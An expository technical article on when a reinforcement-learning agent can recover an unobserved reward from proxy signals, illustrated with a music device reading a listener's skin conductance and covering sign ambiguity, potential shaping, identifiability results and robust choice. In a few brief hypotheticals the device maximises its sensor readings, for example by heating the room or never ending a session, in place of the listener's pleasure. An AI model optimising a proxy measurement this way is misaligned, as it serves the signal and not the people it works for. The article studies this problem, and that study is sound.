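# Recovering an Unobserved Reward from Proxy Signals, and the Assumptions This Requires

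## A reward that is never measured and signals that depend on it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. Textbook versions of the problem give the agent this reward after every action, but in many tasks nobody can supply it. For example, a machine could sensibly maximise how pleased a person is with what it does for them, but instruments can measure only by-products of that pleasure, such as a brain response, a facial expression, a heart rate or a click. The question is when an agent that sees only such by-products can learn enough about the reward to choose the best behaviour.

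A device that plays music might adjust its choices to please one listener. Its only sensor is a pair of electrodes on the listener's fingers, which measure skin conductance, or how easily a small current passes through the skin. Conductance rises when the sweat glands become active. The device should maximise the listener's pleasure, but it receives only conductance readings.

### The standard model, with one number missing

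Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state (the track now playing, the hour of the day) and the agent takes an action (keep the track, change it). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

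Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The latent reward R is the quantity that the agent ought to maximise but that nobody observes directly, here the listener's pleasure. A signal is anything measurable whose value depends at least partly on the latent reward. The link is the rule, usually noisy, by which the latent reward and possibly other things produce the signal. It can be written as L(y | r), the probability of a reading y when the reward is r. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner in this position, which gets a vector of feedback after each action and has to work out for itself what the vector means.

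Even perfect data may not determine a single reward function. A data source determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The reward is then "identifiable up to" those transformations, meaning that unlimited data would narrow it down to a family of functions that differ only by them. For example, the functions may differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies the reward by a constant a > 0 and adds a constant b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

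Some ambiguity is harmless, because the device needs to know what to play, not measure the listener's pleasure in a particular unit. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer in the intended use. If every candidate recommends the same policy, the device can pick any of them. Disagreement between candidates is a problem, and hidden variables make it more likely. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that such variables generally cannot be identified without some assumption about how they produce the data.

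### Reversing the reward and the link together

Suppose a reward function R and a link L fit the readings. Define a second reward R′ = −R and a second link L′(y | r) = L(y | −r), which treats a reward of −3 exactly as L treats +3. Then, for every state s and action a,

L′(y | R′(s, a)) = L(y | −R′(s, a)) = L(y | R(s, a)).

Every reading has the same probability under both pairs. Neither a longer recording nor a better experiment will distinguish the pairs, because the equation holds for every state the device could visit and every action it could take.

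Suppose the device has three tracks, and conductance averages 2, 5 and 8 microsiemens while they play. In one account, the listener's pleasure is −3, 0 and +3, and conductance equals 5 plus pleasure plus noise. In the other, pleasure is +3, 0 and −3, and conductance equals 5 minus pleasure plus noise. Both accounts produce the same readings. A device that adopts the first account plays the third track forever. If the second account is true, it collects −3 at every step, for a return of −30 at γ = 0.9, where the first track would have earned +30. For any reward, reversing its sign also reverses the sign of every policy's expected return, so the best policy under one account is the worst under the other.

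A Bayesian prior, the weight a designer gives each account before seeing data, does not let the device determine which account is right. If the designer starts with odds of three to one that high conductance means pleasure, the odds are still three to one after a million readings. The designer may well be right, but the basis for those odds came from outside the readings.

Like reversal, any one-to-one relabelling of the reward values leaves the readings unchanged if the link first undoes the relabelling. So if the link is unrestricted, the readings can at best show whether two situations have the same reward, but not which reward is higher.

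Skin conductance is even harder to interpret than this example suggests. In *Could electrodermal activity detect emotions soon?*, Aldosky and Bari (2025) explain that it tracks the arousal of the sympathetic nervous system, so anger, fear and happiness may produce similar readings. In *Facial thermal variations*, Kosonogov, De Zorzi and colleagues (2017) showed 24 students pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. They found larger skin responses to the emotional pictures, with no significant difference between pleasant and unpleasant ones. A sample of 24 is too small to establish that there is no difference, but suppose conductance does depend only on how strong the feeling is. Then we can flip the sign of each track's reward separately, without changing the link, and still predict the same readings. Ten tracks with non-zero rewards therefore leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reward functions that fit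 equally well. Nobody can narrow these down by saying which end of the signal is good, because a high reading can mean either a strongly positive or a strongly negative reward.

Adding sensors helps less than one might hope, and a recent result on human judges shows why. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour and the agent infers a reward from their choices. Some judges are careful, some answer at random and some consistently choose the worse stretch. The model gives each judge k a trust value αₖ. The probability that the judge prefers the first stretch is σ(αₖ × ΔR), where ΔR is the first stretch's reward minus the second's and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A negative αₖ means that the model should reverse that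 judge's answers.

The verdicts can sort judges into opposing camps but cannot show which camp is right, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves each product αₖ × ΔR unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the largest trust value is scaled to a fixed size and the judges' comparisons overlap enough, the reward is identifiable up to an added constant and one global sign. To choose the sign, they assume that reliable judges outnumber adversarial ones. Their procedure starts from a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every judge, so the larger camp sets the initial direction. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it recovered the correct sign about 99% of the time, but the verdicts alone cannot show whether such a majority exists. The music device would face the same problem with a second sensor. If heart rate falls whenever conductance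 rises, the device can infer that the two move in opposite directions, but not which one rises with pleasure.

### When the signal is what a person does

The same behaviour can come from opposite preferences, even though behaviour looks like a better source. A listener who skips the third track every time presumably dislikes it, but someone who loved the track and reliably pressed the wrong button would leave the same record.

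Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of this worry. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. They assume that an observer knows the person's policy π and the environment perfectly but cannot see R or p, so that the result does not depend on a shortage of data. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

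Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. So behaviour can't rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

An agent that knows this little about the reward cannot avoid the risk of high regret, which is the return a policy loses by comparison with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward readings may be arbitrarily corrupted. Whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. In a single choice between two tracks, with rewards between −1 and +1, the largest possible regret is 2. A device that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of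 at most 1, and no device can guarantee less for every possible listener.

Theorems of this kind usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations, and the surprising part of the paper is the argument that simplicity does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair yields the policy (just apply the planner to the reward), so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that floor, because a few extra instructions build each of them from the policy:

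- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The reversal also works here if we negate both the planner p and the reward R. Define the negated planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if the sensible pair fits, a pair describing a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite of everything fits too.

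The case against simplicity is only partly proved. Given a programming language that expresses basic operations briefly, the absurd pairs are provably nearly as short as any pair can be. The claim that the sensible pair is noticeably longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports by pointing to the amount of detail in human bias and to the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe. A critic can answer that something complicated may still be the shortest way to produce a given behaviour, and that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to find laws of nature, since one can always pair a law that does nothing with a list of everything that happens. The physics comparison has some force but is inexact, because predicting the listener does not require a split into planner and reward. The device needs the split because it must serve the reward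 and correct for the planner.

This objection does not rule out the negated pair. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, the negated pair would be only a few bits longer. The exact difference would depend on the programming language, and no further observation would widen it. People reject the idea that their neighbours systematically act against their own desires because they assume that people mostly act to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs, which observers share but did not get from observation, "normative assumptions".

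*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a related result for people who compare options without attending fully to them. In its model, a person's choice between two options depends on the difference in reward, how much attention they pay to that difference, and a default leaning unrelated to reward. For any candidate rewards and any non-negative levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. The reversed reward therefore fits too, even though no one in the model treats a higher reward as a reason to reject an option. The paper concludes that more passive samples or a larger reward model cannot, on their own, recover the ranking a person would give on reflection.

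### Two neighbouring problems that are easier

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the choices of an agent that the observer assumes is competent, or competent apart from random slips. This assumption fixes how reward relates to behaviour, including the direction, since a competent agent heads towards reward. It leaves only a modest ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that expert behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping, a change that leaves the best policy the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this field to economists' study of choices over time, illustrates the size of the gap. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but a policy contains only 30 free numbers, one fewer per state, because the probabilities in each state must sum to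 one.

However, the competence assumption has to be close to right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that, where actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The assumption also can't be applied to a listener's sweat glands, because they don't choose actions.

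The other related problem is learning from reward readings that are noisy but on a known scale. If the device received the listener's pleasure plus random error averaging zero, it could estimate the pleasure by taking the mean of many readings. With errors of standard deviation 2, the mean of 400 independent readings has a standard error of 0.1, and more readings shrink it further. Averaging 400 conductance readings can estimate average conductance just as well, but it doesn't show how conductance relates to pleasure.

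### Five kinds of assumption

What separates the music device from these easier cases is knowledge about the link, and that knowledge comes in five kinds.

1. Direction is outside knowledge of which end of the signal is good, for instance that this listener's conductance rises with delight and falls with displeasure.
2. Shape restricts the link to some family, such as the monotone links, under which a higher reward always gives a higher signal, or a higher average signal if there is noise.
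3. Independence from other causes means that, once the reward is known, the signal carries no further information about the situation or the action, a condition that fails for conductance if heat, humidity, movement or caffeine shifts the readings, as Aldosky and Bari report they can.
4. Calibration ties readings to amounts of reward through outside information, such as a set of occasions on which somebody already knew the reward.
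5. Stability under optimisation means that the link still holds once the device starts choosing whatever raises its estimate of the reward, which it would not if the device could also control the heating and found that a hot room works better than any track.

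## Changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same

The music device needs only a reward function with the right optimal policies, not the exact one. Skalse and colleagues give their test for harmless ambiguity a precise form. Let f be the rule that turns a reward function into data, given unlimited observation, and let g turn a reward function into whatever the designer wants from it, such as its set of optimal policies. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

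f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose conductance is known to average 5 plus the listener's pleasure. Two reward functions that produced the same average readings would then be identical, so the condition would hold for any use. If it were not known whether pleasure raises or lowers conductance, the condition would fail, because a reward and its reverse would fit the same readings but make different tracks best. Further processing of the readings could not fix this, because the results would also be the same under both rewards.

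The theorems below assume that the observer knows f. The device lacks this information for conductance, but the theorems are still useful because they show how wrong a recovered reward can be without changing the best policy, however that reward was obtained.

### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. The shaped reward is

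R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A corridor has a start s₀, a middle s₁ and a goal, where the task ends. The agent gets 10 on arriving at the goal and nothing before, and the discount γ is 0.9. The return from s₀ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the potentials of s₀, s₁ and the goal are 0, 5 and 0, the reward for the first step becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the second becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5. The return from s₀ is then 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before.

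Shaping keeps the order of policies the same because the potentials of all states after the first cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) to the return. The second step subtracts Φ(s₁) from a reward that is discounted by γ, which removes γΦ(s₁) from the return. Along any path, the only change left is the subtraction of the starting state's potential, so every policy's return from a given state changes by the same amount. If Φ(s₁) = 5, for example, every policy's return from s₁ falls by 5.

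Leaving out the subtraction can change the best policy. Suppose the agent can also step back from s₁ to s₀, and a designer adds a bonus of 4.5 for each move from s₀ to s₁ to encourage progress. Walking to the goal now earns 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. Walking back and forth forever earns 4.5 on every second step, for a return of 4.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 23.7, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Under shaping, the step back adds a reward of −5, which is −4.5 after one step's discount and cancels the bonus.

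Adding the same constant c to every step is also a form of shaping if the task never ends. It corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so adding 1 per step at γ = 0.9 corresponds to a potential of −10. If average conductance were 5 plus pleasure, the device could maximise conductance without subtracting the 5.

The constant can change the best policy if the agent can influence when the task ends, because the potential must be zero at the end of the task. Suppose the device can end the session, and the listener's pleasure would average −1 per step if it continued. Continuing for ever has a return of −10 and stopping has a return of 0, so stopping is better. Measured in conductance, continuing gives 4 per step and a return of 40, while stopping still gives 0, so a device that maximised conductance would never stop.

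### Redistribution, scaling and the full class

Skalse and colleagues define another harmless change, S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state. It can alter the rewards for particular outcomes as long as the average for each state and action stays the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)].

Suppose that pressing shuffle plays one of two songs with equal probability, and that the listener's pleasure is 4 with the first song and 0 with the second, for an average of 2. Rewards of 2 and 2, or of 100 and −96, have the same average, so every policy has the same expected return under all three pairs. If a state can never follow a given action, the reward for that transition can take any value without changing expected returns.

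Positive scaling, R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0, is simpler still. It multiplies every return by c and so leaves their order unchanged.

Many other changes alter the order of the returns but keep the best policy. Skalse and colleagues describe the full class, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

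with equality when a is optimal under R₁ and only then. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The inequality means that no action can do better than Ψ(s), and the condition on equality means that the actions which achieve it are the same ones as before.

With the original rewards for walking forward in the corridor, Ψ is 9 at s₀, 10 at s₁ and 0 at the goal. If the agent can also wait at s₀ for a reward w, walking forward is still best as long as w + 0.9 × 9 < 9, so w can be anything below 0.9. Walking to the goal is best both at w = 0.8, where waiting for ever has a return of 8, and at w = −1,000, where it has a return of −10,000.

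A well-chosen potential can also make the best policy easier to find. Suppose each state's potential equals the best return available from it (9, 10 and 0 in the corridor), and that waiting at s₀ and stepping back from s₁ originally earn nothing. After shaping, both forward steps have a reward of 0, waiting has −0.9 and stepping back has −1.9. These numbers are reward prediction errors, meaning the reward received plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. An agent that just takes the largest immediate reward now behaves optimally. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that repeatedly adjust the reward until taking the largest immediate reward is optimal.

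### What different data determine

How much of the reward an observer can recover depends on the source of the data. Skalse and colleagues determined how much can be recovered from several sources, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise.

The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β > 0 controls how reliably the agent picks the better option. An agent that maximises causal entropy also chooses at random, but it accounts for its own randomness when planning, because it maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions.

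| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Do the data fix the best policy? | Do they fix the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function of a known policy | S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising behaviour | S′-redistribution and potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | Only in special cases |
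| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from the starting states | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps that can never occur | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences between gambles over such trajectories | The same, plus positive scaling | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, the starting states need equal potentials because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing a trajectory from each would reveal the difference.

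An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one that never does. A perfect agent's choices show only which option is best, while a Boltzmann-rational judge's mistakes also show how much better it is, because they become rarer as the difference in return grows. If β = 1 and the judge prefers the first of two trajectories 88% of the time, the first trajectory's return must be about 2 higher, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

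The information about how much the returns differ comes from the assumed model of the person's mistakes. If the person picked the worse trajectory 12% of the time however large the difference, an observer could learn only which trajectory was better from the same record. An observer who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 will infer differences twice as large as the real ones, but this scaling doesn't change the best policy. Comparisons without any mistakes reveal the order of the returns but not the gaps between them, and the order alone may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

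Unless all policies earn the same return, the data from any source in the table are enough to tell whether the true reward is R or −R, because the observer knows or assumes from the start which way the data depend on the return.

### The best policy and the ranking of all policies

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

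The theorem permits so few changes because policies can be random. Suppose the device has three tracks with rewards of 8, 6 and 1. Changing the 6 to a 2 keeps the tracks in the same order, but it makes always playing the second track worse than tossing a coin between the other two, which earns 4.5 on average. If the device's world has only one state, the only permitted changes are positive affine ones, because redistribution needs more than one possible next state and shaping reduces to adding a constant.

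A designer with a perfect optimiser could ignore how the reward ranks policies below the best one. In practice, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Suppose the true rewards of the three tracks are 8, 6 and 1, and the recovered rewards are 8, 1 and 6. A perfect optimiser plays the first track under either reward. An optimiser that overlooks the first track and uses the recovered rewards to choose the best of the rest will play the third. At γ = 0.9, the third track gives a true return of 10, while the second would have given 60.

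*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how common this gap is. Unless there is only one state and two actions, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal actions in every state but ranks the policies differently. The paper also shows that the best policy is easier to recover than the ranking when the observer has the wrong model of behaviour. If the observer assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational, the recovered reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal ones most often. For the recovered ranking to be right, the person must really be Boltzmann-rational, and the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such margin for error.

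Recovered rewards are rarely exactly right, so a designer also needs to measure how wrong one is. Comparing reward values directly is misleading, because R and 1,000R may be far apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are very close but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics, which remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescale each reward to a standard size and then measure the distance d between the results.

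The distance limits how much a wrong reward can cost. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under R₁ and R₂. If J₂(π₂) is at least as high as J₂(π₁), then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. So if an agent moves from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ recommends it, its loss under the true reward R₁ is at most a fixed multiple of d, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the standard version it cannot exceed 1, the value for a reward and its negative when some policies are better than others.

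### Recovering the reward up to a constant

Behaviour in a single environment leaves the potential undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour in a second one can often determine it. They consider an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy, or unpredictability, of its choices, and whose reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and action. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward function that would produce this policy and make v(s) the agent's best achievable value from each state:

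r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

The policy determines the first term. The rest is shaping with potential −v, averaged over the next state, and the policy does not determine v. For example, a listener might choose a track because they enjoy it or because of what usually follows it, and their choices alone don't show how much each reason contributed.

Observing a second listener with the same tastes but a different discount can separate these motives. Suppose a listener either stays on the current playlist or switches between two playlists, A and B, at each step, and let λ = 1. The first listener cares only about the present, so γ = 0. Their log odds of staying on A are 1, so staying has an immediate reward 1 higher than switching. The second listener has γ = 0.9, and their log odds of staying on A are 2.8. The additional 1.8 must come from the future and equals 0.9 × [v(A) −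 v(B)], so being on A is worth 2 more than being on B. Putting this difference into the formula gives all the rewards up to one shared constant.

The general theorem covers two agents with the same reward but different discounts or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for r, and setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for the 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if these equations determine at least one agent's values up to a constant, which also determines the reward up to a constant.

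The condition fails if actions have no effect on what happens next. Nobody could then learn from a listener's choices whether the listener is happier in the morning than in the evening, because no choice makes the morning come sooner. Even when the condition holds, the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. For example, discounts of 0.9 and 0.899 would be much less useful than discounts of 0.9 and 0.

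A known deadline can replace a second discount. If the reward for each state and action does not change over time and the observer knows the final payoff, the last choice depends only on the immediate reward and that payoff. Each earlier choice depends on one more future step, so the observer can separate immediate from future rewards by comparing early and late choices. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if all states are reachable after the same number of steps and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

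A world that alternates strictly between day and night shows why the reachability condition is needed. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward changes no decision, because the discounted changes from each day and the night after it sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by Amin and colleagues, in which an observer watches an agent in several suitably chosen environments. The observer recovers a state-only reward, up to an added constant and a positive scale. The scale stays unknown because there is no entropy term, so the agent's choices do not show how strongly it prefers one option to another.

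### Using a recovered reward in a different environment

Designers often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in simulation. A redistribution that was harmless in the first environment can change which policy is best in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for some actions, redistributing the true reward in the old environment can give those actions any average rewards in the new one. Data that leave redistribution undetermined can't rule out any of the resulting reward functions.

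In the shuffle button example, the true rewards were 4 for the first song and 0 for the second, with equal probabilities. An update raises the first song's probability from 50% to 51%, which raises the true average reward from 2 to 2.04. An observer might instead have recovered rewards of −598 and 602, which also average 2 at equal probabilities. After the update, their average is 0.51 × (−598) + 0.49 × 602 = −10, and the device stops using shuffle. If the recovered rewards were 402 and −398, which also average 2 before the update, the new average would be +10.

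Skalse and Abate strengthen the result. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, however slightly, two rewards that fit the old data can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure d allows. This holds for data from optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising behaviour.

They prove the same for a change of discount if actions affect what happens next, and the reason is easy to see. Shaping at one discount γ₁ looks like this at another discount γ₂:

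γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets does not change the best policy under the new discount. The remainder is a bonus for entering states with high potential, and the old data do not limit how large the potential can be. If the discount falls from 0.9 to 0.89, a state with a potential of 1,000 adds a spurious bonus of 10 each time it is entered.

These results are less alarming if the designer knows roughly how large the rewards can be. The misleading rewards for shuffle were enormous and nearly cancelled each other. If every song's reward must lie between −10 and 10, two rewards that average 2 must each lie between −6 and 10, and the average after the update must lie between 1.84 and 2.16. A small change in the environment can then do only limited damage, although a large one is still dangerous.

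The redistribution result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there are no separate outcomes to redistribute it among. The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes this kind of reward, so it does not contradict the result. If rewards did depend on the next state, two environments would reveal at most two different average rewards for each action, which is too few to determine the rewards for three or more outcomes.

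Even when rewards cannot depend on the next state, learning from one environment is unsafe, because a shaped reward that fits that environment can be wrong in another. In the corridor, the shaped reward written as a function of state and action is 4.5 for pressing forward at s₀. If the door jams, pressing forward leaves the agent at s₀, and it collects 4.5 at every attempt, for a return of 45, although the true reward is 0. When the formula includes the next state, a failed attempt correctly earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. In that form, shaping keeps the same best policies under any transition probabilities, provided that the discount does not change.

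For the music device, a sensible option is to include the current song in the state and let pleasure depend only on that song. A song must then have the same pleasure value whether the listener chose it or shuffle played it. If the device can also play each song directly and has a correct model of how the signal depends on pleasure, it can determine whether the two songs' values are 4 and 0 or −598 and 602.

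### Acting when several rewards remain possible

Sometimes the condition at the start fails and no further data are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the condition is all-or-nothing, since a problem fails it whether the remaining candidate rewards disagree disastrously or hardly at all. They also point out that the usual practice of picking any reward that fits the data and treating it as the true one gives no estimate of how bad the result could be.

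Their alternative is to plan for the worst case. Let F be the set of rewards that fit the data, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if the true reward is r. The robust choice is the x that minimises

max L(r, x) over all r in F.

This minimum shows whether the data are good enough for the intended use. If even the best choice could lead to an unacceptable loss, the designer has to find more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

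Lazzati and Metelli apply this to estimating how much better one policy is than another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes the largest and smallest differences in return across the candidate rewards and outputs the midpoint. One example uses a small simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle along it, where the true rewards for visiting the objects are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The true difference in return between the two policies being compared is 0.39. Given six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, the algorithm computes that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It outputs 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary candidate could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

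Halving the worst error is useful, but the range includes positive and negative values, so the feedback does not determine which policy is better. The experiment is also a very easy case because it uses exact knowledge of the policies and the environment.

The same reasoning applies to a music device when conductance could either rise or fall with pleasure. The two candidate rewards for its three tracks are −3, 0, +3 and +3, 0, −3. If the device acts on the wrong candidate, its regret at γ = 0.9 is 60. If it always plays the middle track, its regret is 30 under both candidates, and no policy can guarantee less. The two candidates average to a reward of zero for every track, which matches neither. Lazzati and Metelli note more generally that when the task is to output a reward, the most robust answer may be one that the data have ruled out.

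## What follows if the signal rises whenever the reward rises

Suppose the music device gets a better sensor, whose reading y depends only on the listener's pleasure r and is higher whenever the pleasure is higher. Then y = g(r), where g is an unknown, strictly increasing function. This link is monotone and has no noise, which is more than any real sensor offers. The readings are enough to determine which of two moments the listener enjoyed more, but not how much more. Some decisions need only this order, while others also depend on the size of the differences in pleasure.

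### When the order of the rewards is enough

If each track gives the same pleasure every time it plays and the device has to pick one, it should pick the track with the highest reading, because that track also has the highest reward.

The order is also enough to decide some choices that involve chance. Option A stochastically dominates option B if, for every level t, A is at least as likely as B to give a reward above t. For example, A might give 2, 6 or 9 with equal probability, and B might give 1, 6 or 7 with equal probability. If A dominates B, A's average signal is at least as high as B's under every increasing link. We can show this in the example by pairing the two worst outcomes, the two middle ones and the two best. A's reward is at least as high as B's in each pair, so A's signal is too, and therefore so is A's average signal. The device can check for dominance without knowing g,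 because a reading exceeds g(t) exactly when the reward exceeds t.

If neither option dominates the other, which one has the higher average signal depends on the link. Suppose B's reward exceeds some level t more often than A's does. A link that rises steeply at t and is nearly flat everywhere else will give B the higher average signal, because that average mostly measures how often the reward exceeds t. A link that instead rises steeply at a level A's reward exceeds more often can favour A. So if we know only that the link is increasing, the average signals show which option has the higher expected reward only when one option dominates.

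The same reasoning applies to sequences of a fixed length, because an expected return is a sum of expected rewards. If A's reward dominates B's at every step, A has the higher expected return under every increasing link.

If a reward has only two possible values, any increasing function of it is positive affine, because two points always lie on a straight line. For example, if the listener's pleasure r is always 0 or 1 and the corresponding readings y are 2 and 8, then y = 6r + 2. Maximising the readings therefore maximises the pleasure in a task that never ends, even when outcomes involve chance.

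### Three choices that the order gets wrong

If the reward can take three or more values, the device can fail to maximise the reward when it maximises its readings. Suppose pleasure is never negative and the sensor squares it, so y = r².

Randomness alone can make the device choose wrongly. Suppose it can play a track that always gives a pleasure of 5, or shuffle between two tracks that give 0 and 9 with equal probability. The certain 5 is better, because shuffling averages 4.5. But if the reading is the square of the pleasure, the expected readings are 25 for the certain track and (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5 for shuffling, so the device shuffles. Squaring widens the gaps between high rewards, which makes the device choose gambles too often. A square-root link narrows those gaps and makes it choose gambles too rarely. It would choose a certain 4 over the same shuffle, because the expected readings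 are 2 and 1.5, although shuffling gives more pleasure on average.

Adding rewards over time can cause the same mistake even when nothing is random. A pleasure of 5 followed by another 5 adds up to 10, while 9 followed by 0 adds up to 9. The squares add up to 50 and 81, so the device picks the worse sequence. It makes the same mistake if the second step is discounted at γ = 0.9, because the true returns are then 9.5 and 9, while the returns computed from the squares are 47.5 and 81.

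Even if the signal is a linear function of the reward, an added constant can change the best choice when episodes differ in length, as it did when the device could end the session. One song with a reward of 3 is better than two songs with a reward of 1 each, but if the sensor adds 2 to every reward, the single song totals 5 and the pair totals 6.

### Why the link has to be a straight line

The mistake with chance is unavoidable unless the link is positive affine. Suppose a link g preserves the best choice in every lottery, so that whichever option has the highest expected reward also has the highest expected signal. Take any three rewards l < m < h. Compare m for certain with a lottery that gives h with probability p and l otherwise. The lottery's expected reward equals m when

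p* = (m − l)/(h − l).

Above p* the lottery is better, so its expected signal must be higher than g(m). Below p* the certain reward is better, so the lottery's expected signal must be lower. That expected signal is p g(h) + (1 − p) g(l), which changes continuously with p and so must equal g(m) at p* itself. Substituting p* gives

g(m) = g(l) + (m − l) × [g(h) − g(l)]/(h − l).

This is the straight line through the points for l and h. Since the argument holds for any three rewards, the whole link lies on one line, g(r) = ar + b, where a is positive because g is increasing.

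With rewards of 0, 5 and 9, p* is 5/9, or about 56%. If the sensor squares the rewards, the lottery's expected reading exceeds the certain one once the chance of getting the 9 passes 25/81, or about 31%. When that chance is between 31% and 56%, the device takes a gamble it should refuse.

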